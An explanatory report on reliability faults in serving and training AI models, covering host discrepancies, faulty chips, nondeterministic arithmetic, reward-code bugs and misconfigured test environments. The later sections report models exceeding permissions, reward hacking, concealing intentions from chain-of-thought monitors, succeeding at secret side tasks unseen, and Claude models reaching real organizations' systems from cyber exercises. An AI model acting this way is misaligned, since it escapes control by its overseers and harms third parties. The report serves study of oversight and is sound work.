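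The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on the 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. When about 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected no substitutions in the main comparisons after the researchers calibrated it to tolerate honest differences.

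API-TAIL can still miss a substitute model entirely. With longer answers and ordinary user settings, it detected an older Qwen model 69% of the time when that model's answers came from one host, but never when they came from the developer's own platform. A host's settings can therefore hide a substitute as well as make an honest host look suspicious.

The calibration also makes API-TAIL less useful for finding conventional faults. It treats a range of temperatures, penalties and numerical precisions as legitimate, so a host that used one of them by mistake would usually pass. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) excludes changes in temperature or reasoning effort altogether, on the grounds that they bring no extra profit to a company that charges by the token. Azure's fault was such a change, so an audit designed to catch fraud would have ignored it, even though it led to four fewer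 correct answers out of 30.

### Mistakes and cost savings

An outside test can show that a host's results differ from the reference, but not whether the host made a mistake or chose to save money. Artificial Analysis writes that hosts trade accuracy for speed and lower cost, and sometimes "simply ship bugs".

Prices are weak evidence against cost-cutting as the main reason hosts lose accuracy. In the November figures for gpt-oss-120b, the cheapest host per task, CoreWeave, scored 100%, and the second cheapest, DeepInfra, scored 98%. Together charged more than four times as much as either and scored 81%. If hosts mainly lost accuracy by cutting costs and passing on the savings, the cheap ones should score worse, but a host could also keep the savings as profit.

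Finding the cause usually requires changing one part of the system at a time, as the engineer did by building Kimi's prompts outside vLLM. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) uses this approach to compare five ways of running small models on the same hardware. Two of them share the same copy of the model in memory, so any difference between those two must come from the surrounding code. But another, Ollama, loaded its weights from a different file format, so a difference in its scores could come from either the weights or the software.

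### Relying on results from another host

Researchers often test an open model through whichever host is convenient and then report the score as a property of the model. Before Microsoft's repair, a researcher who used Azure would have concluded that gpt-oss-120b at high effort scored 80% on the mathematics exam. The mistake would be more serious in a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A tight output limit or a broken tool parser could make the model look harmless, even though someone who ran the same weights properly would have a much more capable system.

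Refusals may also change between hosts. Developers use a model's normal chat template when they train it to refuse dangerous requests, so a broken template could plausibly make the model refuse less often. A host's safety filter would make the weights look safer than they are. The three tests in the Endpoint Accuracy Index don't measure refusals, so even a score of 100% doesn't show that a host preserves them.

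*AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* (Durner) reports that the smaller gpt-oss-20b model's results on security tests sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more between two setups. The setups used different chips and software, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause, but it suggests that a security result from one setup can be badly wrong for another.

An evaluator can reduce this risk by repeating part of a safety test on the host that will serve users. Suppose a model complies with 1% of dangerous requests on one host and 3% on another. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 800 requests to each host, by the approximation used for Google Play's install rate. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.3%, it would take about 8,000.

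## Measurements of faulty chips and unrepeatable arithmetic

A model hosted with the right weights, template and settings can still give a wrong answer if a chip in one of the servers calculates incorrectly. An error of this kind that no hardware check reports is called silent data corruption. During training, such errors can also change the model's weights.

Chips that work correctly can also give unrepeatable results. They round most of their results, so the final answer depends on the order of the steps in a calculation, which can vary between runs. The same model on the same server can therefore answer a question differently on two occasions, even with all deliberate randomness switched off.

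### How a chip returns a wrong number

A processor has billions of transistors. A weak one may fail only at certain temperatures or voltages, or only with certain inputs, so factory tests can miss it. Others wear out with use. Memory usually has error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a changed bit, but these codes can't detect an error made during a calculation. If a faulty circuit multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 5, the memory will store the 5 without reporting an error.

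The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. In the 16-bit format bf16, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504. Flipping the lowest bit of the exponent, the part that sets a number's scale, gives 1. Flipping the exponent's highest bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

### Defective processors at Meta and Google

Large companies had found defective processors in their data centers before chatbots became popular. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta, involving a program that calculated each stored file's size before decompressing it. One machine sometimes calculated a size of zero for a file that wasn't empty, so the program never wrote the file out. Files went missing from the database, but the machine's logs showed nothing wrong.

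Engineers eventually traced the problem to core 59, one of the processing units on the machine's chip. It always computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1⁵² right. To find the faulty instruction, the engineers had to reduce a 430,000-line listing of machine code to 60 lines.

Meta then tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with such defects. Google reported the same problem that year. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls the defective cores "mercurial" and notes that a small change in code can make them much more or less reliable. Presumably, the new code uses the defective circuit more or less often. If so, a harmless software update could look like the cause of a hardware error.

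*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centers cause silent corruption, and finds no material improvement in recent chip generations. The figures behind the estimate are lower bounds, because tests don't find every defective chip. At 1,000 per million, a training job on 16,000 chips would use about 16 that are defective at some point in their lives. This doesn't show how many wrong results those chips would produce, because a defective chip may fail only for certain inputs, as core 59 did.

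### Interruptions in large training runs

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, so one bad chip can disrupt the whole job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the job used 16,384 GPUs and 419 of the interruptions were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed six of the unexpected interruptions (1.4%) to silent data corruption. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

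*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a higher share in a later log, from a job on about 32,000 GPUs. It classifies 37 of the interruptions, or 5.5%, as numerical problems and silent data corruption. This category is broader than Meta's, so the two shares don't show that corruption became more common. The 37 interruptions came from only seven machines, so each machine stopped the job about five times on average. Finding the cause took from several hours to several days.

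Neither log includes corruption that nobody noticed. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists silent corruption among the failures that give no clear signal of where the fault is.

### The same model on faulty and healthy machines

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied how unnoticed corruption affects a model. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud platform's tests, some of which had been healthy at first and began to fail only after use in training. They paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. They had confirmed that healthy machines gave exactly the same results as one another, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware. This provides the comparison with the intended weights that the counterfactual test requires.

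In one test, three of the machines made no errors, while the worst got 2.9% of the values from one type of calculation wrong. Some wrong values differed from the correct ones by a factor of more than 100.

The errors had much less effect on the gradient, the list of numbers that determines how each training step changes the weights. When the researchers reset the faulty machine's weights to the correct ones after each step, so that errors could not build up, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

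When Ma and colleagues let errors build up, the loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) stayed nearly identical on every pair of machines, but the weights drifted apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model quickly diverged from the healthy machine's copy. Models drifted at similar speeds on machines with very different error rates. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only pushes training onto a different path, and training itself then widens the gap.

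Two healthy machines that read the training data in different orders will also end up with different weights, so different weights aren't necessarily worse. To check whether the faulty machines produced worse models, the researchers used them to further train an existing model, Mistral-7B, on multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as the one trained on a healthy machine, and their answers differed from that model's no more than they would after a change in the order of the data.

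In one serious exception, a machine's loss jumped near the end of training on a reading-comprehension task, and the finished model scored zero, compared with 90.8% for the copy trained on the healthy machine. Guessing would score far above zero, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Any routine test would catch this before release. More worryingly, one machine consistently produced wrong gradients while its loss remained identical to the healthy machine's, so engineers who watched only the loss would not have noticed.

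In these experiments, a faulty machine did all of a model's training. In a large cluster, the program averages gradients from many machines, which should dilute one machine's small errors. But the experiments were much shorter than a real training run, which the researchers think may be why they saw no jumps in the loss during training from scratch.

### Injected faults

Defective machines are rare and each behaves differently, so researchers also inject artificial errors into working ones. This lets them repeat a fault thousands of times and control how often it occurs. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped one bit in the inputs to a matrix multiplication while training a small language model.

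| Training steps with an injected fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---:|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Occasional faults did no measurable harm because later training steps corrected them. Faults mattered only when they changed an exponent bit, and they mattered most in the backward pass, the part of each step that computes the gradient.

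The experiments also showed that a common safeguard can fail silently. Training programs usually limit the size of a gradient by multiplying it by τ/*G* when its size *G* exceeds a threshold τ. If a fault makes *G* infinite, this factor becomes zero, and the program discards everything it learned from that step's data. In a large cluster, one faulty chip could waste a step's work by thousands of working chips without stopping the job.

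Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, used more realistic errors. They simulated defects in the design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 of the resulting error patterns. They then used these to simulate one defective GPU out of 16 in each of 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 models. Depending on the number format, 57% to 76% of runs ended with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) within 1% of normal. Faults that affected up to 1% of steps made no clear difference.

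With a fault at every step in the 16-bit format FP16, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as the normal 28.54, but one run in 20 finished at 192 or worse.

The number format also affected how visible the damage was. For the smaller model, 41.9% of runs in an 8-bit format crashed and 0.5% finished with a changed perplexity, compared with 16.7% and 11.0% in FP16. A crash wastes more time, but it is safer because nobody will release a model from a crashed run.

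In some runs, the loss looked normal while the weights drifted, as on Ma and colleagues' machines. Tyagi and colleagues found that these models did somewhat worse on two language tests. This is a reason for concern, but ordinary variation between training runs can also cause small differences on such tests.

### How injected faults differ from natural ones

Researchers choose which faults to inject partly for their visible effects. Altenbernd and colleagues concentrated on the bits and calculations that did the most damage, and describe their fault rates as stress tests. In their longest experiments, a fault began about once every 100 steps and lasted up to five steps. If a large training job takes 10 seconds per step and has one corruption event a week, that is one event in about 60,000 steps, hundreds of times rarer than in those experiments.

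That comparison may make natural faults look rarer than they are, because engineers count only the events they notice. One of Ma and colleagues' machines produced a wrong gradient at every step of an experiment. Natural corruption may therefore be frequent on a bad machine but usually too small to matter, whereas many of the injected faults were large. The injection experiments are good evidence of how a severe fault spreads through training but weak evidence of how often that happens.

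Simulations of chip defects can show what kinds of errors to expect. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in a data-center GPU and examined about 600 million corrupted values. Half had become zero, and most of the rest were ordinary-looking numbers. Only 1.01% were infinite or "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an undefined result such as 0/0.

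Many training programs check for NaN, and this result suggests that the check would miss about 99% of corrupted values. The check could still catch more than 1% of defective chips, because one defect can corrupt thousands of values and a single NaN tends to spread to everything the program computes from it.

### Finding a bad chip by repeating its work

Repeating a calculation on a different chip usually exposes any error, but checking everything this way doubles the computation. Altenbernd and colleagues therefore repeated a training step only when the weights changed by a suspicious amount, which slowed training by about 1%. In tests on a small model, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and the method brought it back to 3.50.

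The recovery was perfect partly because the researchers switched the fault off while they repeated the step. Core 59 would have given the same wrong answer again, so repeating the step on another machine would be a better defense against such a defect.

Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare group of machines that repeats the work of one other group at each step. In a job with 1,000 groups, each with its own copy of the model, the spare would add only 0.1% to the hardware. If the group to check were picked at random and each step took 10 seconds, a group that made an error at every step would run for about 1,000 steps, or just under three hours, before the check caught it. A group that made an error in 1 step in 100 would run for about 100,000 steps, or nearly 12 days.

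These checks work best if healthy machines always give exactly the same result. Otherwise, engineers have to decide whether a small difference comes from a defective chip or from rounding. The team that ran the 32,000-GPU job built a version of its training program that gives repeatable results to help find bad machines.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Results are rounded to fit, so the order of addition can change the answer even when every step is done correctly. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts on the left, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

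A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. The programs that run it rarely let the order in which parts of a chip finish affect a sum, and a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, therefore rejects the common explanation that chance differences in finishing order make the same input produce different results in ordinary text generation.

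The main cause is that the batch size varies. When a server is busy, each part of the chip can add up a whole list of numbers for a different request. When few requests are waiting, some parts would otherwise be idle, so the software may split one list among several parts and combine their totals.

Suppose each result is rounded to three significant digits and the list to add is 1,230, 4, 4 and 4. If one part adds the list from left to right, it gets 1,230. If two parts share the list, one adds 1,230 + 4 and gets 1,230, the other adds 4 + 4 and gets 8, and the combined total rounds to 1,240. The number of other people using the server at that moment can change how the list is split, and so can change a user's answer.

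### A thousand answers at temperature zero

Real formats keep more digits than this, so the differences are much smaller. As with quantization, these differences can change the answer at temperature zero if two tokens have almost the same score. Every later token depends on the one the model picked, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

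The company then rewrote the relevant calculations so that they always added numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal software and 55 with the new version, or 42 after an improvement to one part. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimize the new code, so the slowdown could probably be reduced further.

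Varied answers aren't necessarily wrong. Queens is in New York City, for example, so an answer naming either place could be correct. The variation does most users no harm, but it makes it harder for engineers to reproduce a bad answer or tell whether a software change caused it. It is not a conventional fault if the provider knowingly chose the faster calculation.

### Different probabilities in reinforcement learning

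Small rounding differences can do more damage in reinforcement learning. Developers often use an inference engine to generate sample answers quickly, and a separate training program to recompute each token's probability and update the weights. Both programs have the same weights, but they may add numbers in different orders and so assign different probabilities to the same token.

As an exaggerated example, suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 20%, while the training program gives it 10%. The token appears in the samples twice as often as it would under the training program's probabilities, so any reward for it has twice as much influence as it should. Importance weighting, a standard correction, multiplies that influence by 0.10/0.20, or one half.

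Real differences are far smaller, but they can compound over a long answer. If every token's probability is off by 0.1% in the same direction, the probability of a 4,096-token answer is off by a factor of about 60. In practice, errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

Thinking Machines tested the effect by training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. Without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through training, around the same time as the difference between the two programs' probabilities jumped. Training went smoothly when the company used importance weighting as a correction, and also when it made the two programs' arithmetic identical and used no correction.

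The mismatch is a conventional fault if the developers meant to train on samples from the model's own probabilities, even though each program may work correctly by itself. The experiment shows that it can ruin a training run, but three runs on one type of task are too few to estimate how often that happens. Importance weighting prevented the collapse without requiring slower inference software. A collapse is hard to miss, but a smaller mismatch could change what a model learns without causing one, and measuring that would require comparing the finished models' behavior.

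### Lost training time and harm to users

Lost training time is the best-documented effect of faulty chips, and silent corruption seems to account for little of it. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that more than 90% of the time in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run was productive. All interruptions together therefore took less than 5.4 days, or an average of under 19 minutes for each unexpected interruption. Even if the six interruptions caused by silent corruption each took ten times that average, together they took less than 19 hours. The same paper reports 97% productive time for a three-month ByteDance job on 9,600 GPUs.

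There is much less evidence about harm to users. Meta's missing files were a real loss, but they had nothing to do with AI. Chen and colleagues report that Microsoft's records include faulty GPUs that produced gibberish. The compiler error that gave some Claude users wrong tokens in 2025 was a software fault on working chips. The training experiments measured loss, weights and test scores, but none of them tracked what happened when a corrupted model was deployed.

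Users usually can't tell a server fault from a model's mistake, so the small number of reports is weak evidence that corruption rarely reaches them. Suppose 1 server in 1,000 has a defective chip that spoils 1% of its answers, and the model gives a wrong answer to 1 question in 100. The chips then spoil 1 answer in 100,000, and the model's own mistakes are about 1,000 times as common. In this example, replacing every defective chip would barely change how often users get a wrong answer.

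## Developers' disclosures of bugs in training code

A faulty chip usually pushes training off course in no particular direction, so later steps tend to correct small errors. A bug in the code that scores a model's answers can be much worse because it pushes training in the same direction at every step, so the model learns the wrong behavior as thoroughly as it would have learned the right one.

OpenAI described one such bug in 2019 and another in 2026, and Anthropic disclosed two errors of a similar kind in 2026.

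### Why repairing the code doesn't repair the model

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using only the scores from a reward function, which are meant to reflect what the developers want. If a bug gives rude answers slightly higher scores than polite ones, training makes the model ruder while a graph of the average score shows steady improvement.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be rude or polite, and a bug in its training code rewards rudeness, so that each training step multiplies the odds of a rude answer by 1.01. Nobody would notice the effect of one step, but after 1,000 steps the odds are about 21,000 to 1. An engineer then finds the bug and corrects the code so that tone no longer affects the score. The odds stay at about 21,000 to 1 because nothing in the corrected code lowers them. Rewarding politeness would eventually help, but the program can reward only answers the model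 writes, and at first only about one in 21,000 would be polite.

Anthropic fixed its 2025 serving faults by rolling back or correcting the software. To undo a training fault completely, engineers have to return to a snapshot of the model saved before the bug took effect and repeat all the training since then. That can be very expensive, and it is possible only if they know when the bug began.

### The reversed sign in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment

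The best-known example comes from an early experiment in training language models on human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a particular style, such as a cheerful one. Paid labelers read four continuations of a passage and picked the best. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then trained GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly.

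A model can sometimes get a high score by writing strange text that the reward model judges badly. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2:

*R* = *r* − β log(π/ρ)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a text, π is the probability that the model in training would write it, and ρ is the probability that the original model would. The logarithm is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Its average over texts written by the model in training, called the divergence, grows as that model moves away from the original. The setting β controls the strength of the penalty.

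Ziegler and colleagues report that reorganizing their code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. As a result, the model was trained to produce natural language with negative sentiment.

Taken literally, this explanation doesn't work, because reversing both terms would reward the model for moving away from natural language. The table shows the possible cases for three kinds of model, using invented scores and divergences. The cheerful model has a score of 2, the vile one −2 and the one that writes gibberish 0. The two fluent models each have a divergence of 10, and the gibberish model has 200. β is 0.1, the value the researchers used in one of their other tasks.

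| What the bug reverses | Formula | Cheerful | Vile | Gibberish |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | *r* − β × divergence | **1** | −3 | −20 |
| Reward and penalty | −*r* + β × divergence | −1 | 3 | **20** |
| Reward only | −*r* − β × divergence | −3 | **1** | −20 |
| Penalty only | *r* + β × divergence | 3 | −1 | **20** |

Training favors the model with the highest total, shown in bold. Whenever the penalty has the wrong sign, gibberish gets the highest total, because the divergence can grow far larger than any reward model score. Only the third case produces fluent text that people hate.

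The third case must therefore have occurred, although this is an inference from the result. The bug probably reversed *R* as a whole, including the penalty, and reversed the penalty a second time elsewhere. The two reversals of the penalty would then have canceled out, leaving only the reward reversed.

The result was worse because OpenAI had instructed labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The reward model learned to score such text very low, and the reversed sign turned the lowest scores into the highest. The language model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the work, calls this "maximally bad output". A more accurate reward model would have made the bug more harmful, because it would have better identified what people least wanted to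 read.

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a safeguard modeled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. A similar control would have let any labeler stop the training.

Such a control works only if people are rating the model's text while it trains, as they were in some of these experiments. Two small tests before training would be more reliable. In the first, engineers could give the scoring code one text that labelers liked and one they disliked, each as likely under the new model as under the old, and check that the liked text gets the higher total. A second pair, with equal scores but different divergences, would check the sign of the penalty. Together, the tests would catch every faulty case in the table.

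### Reward code with access to Claude's reasoning

Bugs are easy to notice when they make a model write only explicit text, or when a training run collapses because two programs do slightly different arithmetic. Anthropic's errors were much harder to notice because they may have changed what its models revealed in their chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action.

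Developers read a model's written reasoning partly to find out whether it means to cheat. An OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, reports that a leading reasoning model often wrote out its plans to subvert a task. GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, was very effective at detecting reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend) when it read this reasoning. But if the reward also depends on the reasoning, training can teach a model to leave such plans out.

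Anthropic generally tried to keep the chain of thought out of its reward calculations. In December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 saying it was continuing this practice. In its February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly incentivize them to make their reasoning look a particular way.

That statement turned out to be wrong for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April about the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a training task). The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same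 error had affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The April report repeats the February sentence but adds the word "generally", so it now says that Anthropic does not "generally" train models in this way.

An earlier, much smaller error of the same kind had also affected Opus 4.6. It involved less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Anthropic had disclosed this error in the model's system card, a report published with its release. It had therefore found the smaller error while one affecting hundreds of times as many episodes remained in its training code.

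An older case, involving Claude Opus 4, is harder to call a fault. Anthropic's *Pilot risk report* (2025) mentions "internal miscommunications" about the reliability of the model's reasoning, which became clear only when METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, asked questions. Redwood Research concludes that Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed to scoring, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. If so, the code may have worked as intended, and the problem was the lack of an agreed plan.

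### Why exposed reasoning is weaker evidence

Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks and admits it in its reasoning 80% of the time. A monitor that reads the reasoning will find cheating on 8% of tasks. Suppose the reward code also reads the reasoning and gives a low score whenever it finds an admission. The model can then score better by cheating less or by admitting it less often.

If the monitor later finds cheating on only 1% of tasks, that result can't show whether the model now cheats on 1.25% of tasks and still admits it 80% of the time, or still cheats on 10% of tasks and admits it only 10% of the time.

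The 8% is an upper limit on the share of Mythos Preview's episodes in which Anthropic's error could have affected the reward, because code that only compares a final number with the right answer would give the same reward with or without the reasoning. One reader who discussed the Redwood post online argued that the error probably had no effect, since the reward in computer and office tasks should depend on whether the model finished the job, whatever it wrote beforehand. Another replied that a model acting as grader might well mark down an answer if the reasoning included a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic's report supports this reply, since it states that the code with access to the reasoning sometimes included preference models, which judge how good a response is.

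Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote a long chain of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. In another test, Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the error, because Opus 4.6 had been trained with the same error and Mythos Preview was also much more capable.

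Later models provide a slightly better comparison. Readers of the Redwood post reported that the error also affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7, and far fewer for Opus 4.8. One of them said the reduction made no significant difference to Opus 4.8's success at secret side tasks or to how well monitors could follow its reasoning. But Opus 4.8 was less able than Anthropic's other recent models to control what it wrote in its chain of thought. This would be expected if exposure had taught the earlier models some control, though the models surely differed in other ways too.

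Anthropic had not relied heavily on this evidence. Its risk reports say that reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to detect harmful intentions, because models often leave out important information. They claim only that a model cannot do much complicated step-by-step reasoning without some of it appearing in the text. In one supporting test, replacing a model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not worsen its results. This is good evidence against a hidden code in the wording, but it can't show whether a model has learned to leave out an embarrassing motive.

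### How easily Anthropic could have found the error

Redwood Research argues that the repeated errors show that Anthropic's development process is inadequate. It says Anthropic should have changed the process after finding the first error in Opus 4.6, at least enough to prevent another of the same kind. It estimates that noticing the larger error during work on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that building a process to catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks.

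Its simplest suggestion is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If an error affects 8% of episodes, a random sample of 100 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of containing no affected episodes. The same sample would have had at most a 1% chance of including the smaller error, which would have taken at least 30,000 examples to find with 95% confidence.

Redwood calls its reconstruction of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation. The estimate of a few hours depends on several conditions, including that the person reading the examples knows the chain of thought should not be there. A representative sample may also not exist until a model has gone through training, so this check might have protected Mythos Preview but not the first model affected.

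Redwood also proposes a test in which engineers change only the reasoning in a finished episode and rerun the reward code, so nobody has to read examples. Suppose an agent writes "I can't find the March sales, so I'll make them up" and then fills in a spreadsheet. The engineers replace that sentence with "The March sales are in the second file" and leave the spreadsheet unchanged. If the score rises, say from 4 to 7, the reasoning probably affects the reward.

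Some graders are themselves language models and may give the same work a 6 one time and a 7 the next, so one episode is not enough. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting an average shift of 0.1 points takes about 1,600 episodes of each kind, by the approximation used for Google Play's install rate. An automated test can easily run that many, but it can still miss a grader whose scores change only in response to rare statements, unless the engineers put such statements into the altered reasoning.

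One reader of the post thought ordinary integration tests, which check how parts of a program work together, should have prevented the problem. A simple version would put a unique string of characters into the chain of thought and reject any training task whose reward code received it. This would detect access without statistics, even if the score didn't change. It might miss a task in which another program summarized the reasoning for the grader, so it would work best alongside Redwood's test.

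Anthropic seems not to have published a reply to the criticism, but it had already conceded much of the argument in its April report. It wrote that the errors it found in training, monitoring, evaluation and security during Mythos Preview's development reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in its safety case, so protecting it was not a top priority, and Redwood doesn't treat the errors as representative of how carefully Anthropic does its other safety work. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the post, doubts that the accidents are the main reason Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models. He suspects that ordinary training on answers has a larger effect. Claude sometimes does part of its thinking in the answer, so training that makes answers look good could also affect how it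 reasons.

### A similar error at OpenAI

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, language models that graded some of OpenAI's training episodes could see the chain of thought. The affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem after building an automatic detector and running it on past training.

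OpenAI argued that the error probably did little damage, because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A measure of how well monitors could judge the models from their reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI had stronger evidence for GPT-5.4 Instant, which was a smaller part of the problem. It repeated that model's training without the error and found no difference on this measure. Anthropic's disclosures include no such comparison with a model trained as intended, and OpenAI did not make one for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

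Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the error would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only then, this would involve 15 episodes in every million for GPT-5.4 Thinking (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). Average scores and a general measure of how easy the model is to monitor would barely change, but over a very large training run the model might still learn to stop mentioning such wishes.

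The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed statements of this kind. OpenAI also ran experiments in which larger amounts of such training did not noticeably change the features of the reasoning it tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. These results are reassuring about those features, but a rare admission might disappear sooner. Outsiders can't estimate the risk much better, because OpenAI treats the total amount of reinforcement learning as a commercial secret.

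OpenAI found its error only because it built a tool to look for it. A developer that has never looked for the bug would have nothing to disclose, so other companies' silence is poor evidence that their training code doesn't have it.

### Training a model out of a learned fault

Early versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, such as giving themselves more access to a system than they were supposed to have. Anthropic thinks this happened mainly because training had not covered enough situations of this kind, and that mistakes in how it built some training tasks may have contributed.

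A training task can teach bad behavior if its scoring code accepts a false solution. Anthropic checks tasks for such flaws before training. It found and fixed many, but missed some and trained the model on the flawed tasks. It also monitors the training itself. When it tested a key part of this monitoring on known examples of reward hacking, the monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. One example it did not reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it.

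Correcting the faulty tasks would not have removed what the model had already learned from them. Anthropic therefore added new training tasks that tempted the model to exceed its permissions or destroy things, and penalized it if it did. Some of these tasks began after the model had already misbehaved, and required it to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse. Anthropic reports that all the severe incidents it saw involved model versions that predated some of its most effective training changes.

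A training fault can also carry over to later models. Anthropic starts training each new model's reasoning partly on transcripts written by earlier models, and the earliest of these had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood warns that future models could inherit concealed reasoning from Mythos Preview through such transcripts, even if their own reward code is correct.

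## Investigations of misconfigured test environments

A model that has learned to take reckless steps can do little damage inside a sealed test, but a configuration error can let it reach systems outside the test. In 2026 this happened in security exercises run for Anthropic. Developers measure how well a new model can break into computers by giving it a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it attacks a made-up company on a private network to find a hidden piece of text. They usually turn off the filters that block hacking in released products, so the exercise is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

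Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. Instructions from Irregular and Anthropic described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet, and four Claude models entered real organizations' systems.

### Four incidents in 481 million records

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and had found three incidents by July 24. Two of the three affected organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

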